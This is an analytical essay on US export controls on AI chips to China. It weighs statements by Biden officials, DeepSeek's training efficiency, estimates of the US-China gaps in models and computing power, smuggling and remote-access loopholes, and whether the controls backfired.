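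This reply explains why BIS couldn't simply license the peaceful buyers, but it doesn't address Ball's point that the military would be the last to run short of chips. To answer that, Sullivan needs a claim he made elsewhere in the interview, that the most advanced general-purpose AI would itself bring a large military and intelligence advantage. Training such a model takes far more chips than a few weapons laboratories would use, and in China commercial companies are the ones trying to do it. Ball is mostly right unless Sullivan's claim is true, in which case keeping those companies short of chips directly serves a military purpose.

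So Sullivan's denial is narrower than it sounds. The policy was supposed to work by slowing China's leading AI companies, and he thought any harm to Chinese medicine would be a small side effect. He made the first point fairly clear in March 2026, when he criticized the Trump administration for letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. He said that a lack of computing power was China's biggest problem in frontier AI and that the United States was now "solving China's problem for it".

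### Raimondo's "fool's errand"

In December 2024, a few weeks before leaving office, Raimondo seemed to reject the policy her department had carried out. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told *The Wall Street Journal*. Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*, reported that she thought the CHIPS Act, with its $53 billion for chip manufacturing and research, "matters more than export controls".

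The interview was about the race to make chips. On whether the United States could stop China's industry from advancing, Raimondo said that "the only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them". *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*, which Nenni posted on an industry forum, reproduces a longer text of the article. It includes her description of export controls as "speed bumps" and her view that keeping sensitive technology from Beijing was still important. The harshest phrases, that restrictions hadn't held back China's progress and were "little more than" speed bumps, are the reporters' paraphrase.

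She had sounded very different a year earlier. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she said at a defense conference in December 2023 (Martin 2023). She warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get around the limits and China could still use it for AI, she would put export controls on it "the very next day". She also asked Congress for more money for BIS, comparing its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets.

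The two statements are partly about different things. In 2023 she was talking about selling China the best American chips, which Washington can block, and in 2024 about China's efforts to build its own, which Washington can make harder but probably can't prevent. She could consistently believe that the United States should keep its best chips from China and that China will eventually make good ones.

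Raimondo's department did not always act as tough as she talked, however. Before BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which the new rule banned, according to one unnamed person who spoke to The Wire China. The person said the White House and three other agencies rejected the idea. The same report says that Raimondo supported other tightening measures, including extending the controls to more countries. BIS did not ban Nvidia's H20 while she was in office, though former officials say they would have got to it.

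### Failure, priorities or a lost argument

Some of the press took Raimondo's remark as an admission of failure. *US Commerce Secretary* (van Gerven, 2025) summarized her as saying that the restrictions were "largely ineffective". But in April 2024 she had cited the weakness of the chip in Huawei's latest phone as a sign that the controls were working (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei’s 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is ‘years behind what we have’*). In the December interview she still called an earlier Huawei phone "not a very good phone".

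The timing doesn't suggest the administration had given up, either. Twenty days before the interview appeared, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. Officials were also preparing limits on AI chip sales around the world, as Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that same week, and they issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January. These rules are better evidence of the White House's views than of Raimondo's, since she didn't decide the policy alone.

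Raimondo was more likely ranking investment above chip controls. "Matters more than" is a comparison, and she had made a similar one in speeches in November 2022 and February 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment, she called in those speeches for a China strategy that focused first on strengthening the American economy. Estevez described his department's job as an "impediment over here and run faster over there". Raimondo also had a reason to stress investment in December 2024. She had led the campaign to pass the CHIPS Act, and Trump, who was about to take office, had called it a bad deal.

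A dispute inside the administration probably also explains some of the remark. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted stronger controls, while Commerce, the US Trade Representative and, most vocally, the Treasury opposed them. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They preferred to keep it dependent on American technology for longer, which would give the United States leverage in negotiations over AI, and they warned that a cutoff would push Beijing to build its own industry. Their position was close to CSET's 2020 dependence strategy. Raimondo shared some of the Treasury's outlook, but Biden sided with the NSC.

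The White House and Commerce disagreed mainly about how far the controls should go. Estevez told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more items and Commerce wanted a more tailored list. He and Chhabra "argued all the time", he said, but "moving in the same direction was not the issue". Raimondo also pushed the Dutch and Japanese governments hard to tighten their own controls. One person familiar with those talks told The Wire China that she was willing to threaten them, which suggests she did not think export controls were useless.

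Raimondo didn't respond when The Wire China asked her for comment in 2025. She came closest to clarifying her position in McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, an interview from after she left office. She said it would be "foolish" to let China have cutting-edge technology with military uses, but that a country wins by selling its technology widely. She argued that controls therefore had to be "precision strikes" on the most sophisticated chips and the equipment to make them, where the United States is truly ahead. She called finding this balance the hardest part of her job. This supports the view that she was ranking two policies and wanted a narrower version of one.

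### What delay is worth

Raimondo and Chhabra differed in tone, but both described the controls as a way to delay China. Raimondo called them "speed bumps." Chhabra thought China could eventually master the hardware, and after leaving office he defended the controls as a way to use the limited time before it did.

They differed over how much the delay would achieve. Raimondo was discussing chip manufacturing, which has no obvious point at which one country wins for good. If controls set China back by five years, the United States benefits for those five years, and after that its position depends on how good its own industry has become. Factories and research are therefore the more important investment, and delay is useful mainly because it gives the United States time to develop them.

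A delay matters much more if something decisive happens during it. Suppose again that the controls set China back five years. If AI that transforms military power arrives in three years, China won't have enough good chips during the most important period. If it arrives in fifteen, China may have caught up by then, with a domestic chip industry that the controls encouraged it to build. The Carnegie Endowment reports that NSC officials also thought early action would have outsized effects, because they expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially with computing power.

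Labenz made a similar point to Sullivan. He expected the controls to limit Chinese AI in the short term, but he was less sure if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2030, since he could imagine China building a chip industry in five years. The Treasury's warning also matters more over a longer period, because China would have more time to respond to the loss of American chips by building its own industry. The value of the delay therefore depends on how soon AI becomes decisive and how quickly China learns to make the chips.

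## How well has the officials' account held up?

The officials were right that China is short of computing power. By late 2026 estimates, the United States has seven to nine times as much, and Huawei can't make enough good chips to close the gap. But the best Chinese models are about four to nine months behind the American ones, which is closer than you would expect with such a large shortage. It is harder to say how much of the shortage the Biden controls caused.

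### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in the last weeks of Biden's term. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had adapted to the first export rule. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on a cluster of that size. DeepSeek priced this at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

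This figure covers only chip time for the training run, not salaries or earlier experiments, but it is still strikingly low. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek used about one-eleventh as many. It saved computation partly with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the model for each piece of text, and partly by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The paper acknowledges that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

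Critics of the controls concluded that good engineering can make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had no such shortage. The H800 matched the H100 in processing power and was legal to buy until October 2023, so V3 shows what a Chinese laboratory could do with good American chips that the first rule allowed. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

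The supporters have the better argument about hardware. A company that learns to train a model with fewer chips can still train a better one with more, and American developers could copy the methods DeepSeek published and run them on larger clusters. But the critics are right that the controls did not keep a Chinese company from getting close to the frontier.

### The gap in models

Many comparisons estimate how many months Chinese models take to match American ones. On the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, an American model has held first place since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind,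 according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. In November the China analyst Dan Wang estimated the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

The gap may have narrowed somewhat in 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, though Epoch's comparison isn't between countries.

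Other analysts compare scores directly, which makes China look closer. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret because when the best models are close to the maximum score on a test, a small difference in points can reflect a large difference in ability.

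Tests of hacking ability showed a much wider gap. Bloomberg's analyst had cited Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as a sign that Chinese success was spreading. That same week, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published their own tests of the model. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. One of the tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Biden's officials worried about cyberattacks in particular, so this result matters more to their case than a general ranking does, although it comes from one preliminary assessment of one model.

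### The gap in chips

The hardware gap is much larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about one-seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Multiplying the number of chips by the power of each, Somala and Bye estimated that Nvidia would produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

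Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, and Somala and Bye doubt that China will produce its own before 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making larger chips and connecting thousands of them in one system, but larger chips have more defects and larger systems have slower links between distant chips.

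Epoch AI's study of two data centers illustrates the gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on Huawei's buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity gives a rough estimate of how much power the computers can draw. The four buildings with dense cooling came to 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and installation.

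The study estimates that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation, equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the estimate for Colossus is right. Converting Huawei chips into H100s is also imprecise. The study counts the 910C as 0.76 of an H100, a higher value than Somala and Bye give the newer Ascend 950.

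Horinger is just one site, but Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese data centers likely to match or slightly exceed it. National estimates show a smaller American advantage, about seven to one according to Wang and nine to one according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* China does better in these totals than in the comparison of Huawei with Nvidia partly because its companies also use many American chips.

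### Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation

Chinese companies bought many of those American chips legally, but they obtained others by smuggling. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found trade data suggesting smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. If a chip like the H100 costs $30,000, that would buy 100,000 of them, more computing power than Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger.

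Chinese developers can also rent American chips in data centers outside China, which BIS left legal in 2023. Much of the recent concern is about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating for supplying computing power to Chinese customers. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Goujon and Reynolds describe reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026 in a scandal involving the company, and Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List later that month.

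A new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. With an H100 at about 15,800 TPP, the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

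DeepSeek's V3 cluster had almost three times that much processing power. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the National Security Council had written the rule with the Treasury, which had opposed strong controls under Biden.

Rhodium Group estimated that the American advantage in computing power in 2027 would double from six to one to twelve to one if Washington enforced controls on rented compute and smuggling and also withdrew the licenses for Nvidia's H200. On the simplest reading, Chinese companies would otherwise get about half of their computing power through those three channels. The scenario depends on assumptions about enforcement and Chinese production, but it suggests that the shortage would be much worse if the controls worked as written.

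The rule does less to limit who runs Chinese models once they exist. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help these models spread abroad. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so a Chinese developer can win foreign users without having enough chips to serve them itself.

Access to American chips still doesn't explain why Chinese models are so close. If leading developers quadruple the computing power behind their best models every year, a developer with one-seventh as much would be about 17 months behind, all else being equal. That is roughly twice the lag that most of the comparisons find. National totals are a poor guide to the computing power used in a training run, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers. But Chinese developers probably also get more out of each chip, through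 better engineering, published research and distillation.

Distillation may explain much of China's AI progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American companies help supply the training data. The committee was arguing for action against Chinese models, and the effect is hard to measure because test scores don't show how much a model learned from another model's answers. If the committee is right, Chinese developers partly rely on American computing power, because they copy from models that American companies have already paid to train. Their progress would then be weaker evidence that China can do without chips.

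### Did the controls backfire?

Nvidia and David Sacks, President Trump's technology adviser, have argued that the controls were based on an underestimate of Chinese companies and enriched Huawei by sending it the customers Nvidia lost. Huang also thought, as Biden's Treasury had, that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. Nvidia stood to gain a great deal from this view, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes Huang's long effort to protect his access to the Chinese market. But the mechanism these critics describe is real, and Khan and Flynn warned of it in 2020.

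The controls almost certainly increased demand for Huawei's chips, but so far Huawei has been limited by supply. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers in China. Extra revenue can't quickly fix this, because no one is allowed to sell China the lithography machines it would need. The argument that the controls backfire is stronger over ten years than over four, because Chinese toolmakers may eventually use that money to develop their own machines.

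Sullivan and Chhabra reply that Beijing was set on making its own chips before Biden's controls. Events since January 2025 partly support them. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, agreed in July to let them resume, and in December decided to allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. Rather than welcoming these offers, Beijing has, according to Rhodium Group, tried to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow. This suggests that access to American chips isn't enough to keep China dependent on them. But by then Beijing had been through years of controls, so its reaction doesn't show how it would have behaved if Biden had kept allowing sales.

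Other critics thought the rules were too loose, and their case is easier to support. The H800 stayed legal for a year, Chinese factories had months to buy foreign tools, and Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad for the rest of Biden's term. Chhabra accepts part of this criticism. He told ChinaTalk that the next steps should be tighter limits on components and servicing for chipmaking tools. He also cited Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to maintain or strengthen the controls. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the evidence on rented and smuggled chips doesn't rely on either man's statements.

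Sullivan defended the controls in his March 2026 interview with The Wire China. He said the Chinese government was promoting the idea that restrictions could never work, and asked why it wanted them removed if that were true. This isn't a very good argument, since a government can resent a policy that is costly or insulting even if it fails. His stronger point was that the difference in computing power between China and the West was "night and day", which the later estimates support. He was more careful about whether that would produce a lasting advantage in AI, saying "the story is yet to be fully written".

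He also admitted that he had misjudged what would happen to the policy. He had expected the second Trump administration to keep and refine the chip controls, because the first had begun them, and its move in the other direction came as "somewhat of a surprise." Planning for continuity was a weakness in the officials' approach. Chip controls widen a lead over several years, so their value depends on what the next administration does.

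### Where would China be without the controls?

Chhabra said critics who point to Chinese successes should ask where China would be if it also had the chips. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, added that without controls SMIC might be ahead of Intel by now.

The right question is how China would have done without the controls, but nobody can observe the answer. It also isn't clear which controls to leave out of the comparison. The first Trump administration had already cut SMIC off from EUV machines and Huawei off from TSMC. If Biden's officials had added no controls, Huawei would probably still be well behind Nvidia, although SMIC could have bought other tools more easily and Huawei could have kept importing high-bandwidth memory.

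Biden's rules probably made the most difference to how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies could buy. Even this effect took time to appear, because Chinese developers trained on chips they had bought before each rule took effect. Models from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of what the controls of late 2023 did. The shortage also changed what Chinese engineers did. DeepSeek might have put less effort into efficiency with 20,000 chips than with 2,000, and some of the methods that made V3 cheap might have come later or from someone else.

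Chinese companies had the money for more American chips, and some smuggled or rented them. Without the 2022 and 2023 rules, they would very likely have bought far more, and the compute gap would be considerably smaller. The effect on their models is less certain. Those models are only months behind American ones even now, so a delay of a few months may be most of what the controls had achieved by 2026.

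That could change if AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, as some of Biden's officials expected. Parrack argues that computing power would then increasingly determine the speed of research and the labor available for it, because a country with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers and more experiments at once. In that case, the officials' focus on hardware would look better than it does from the 2026 model rankings.
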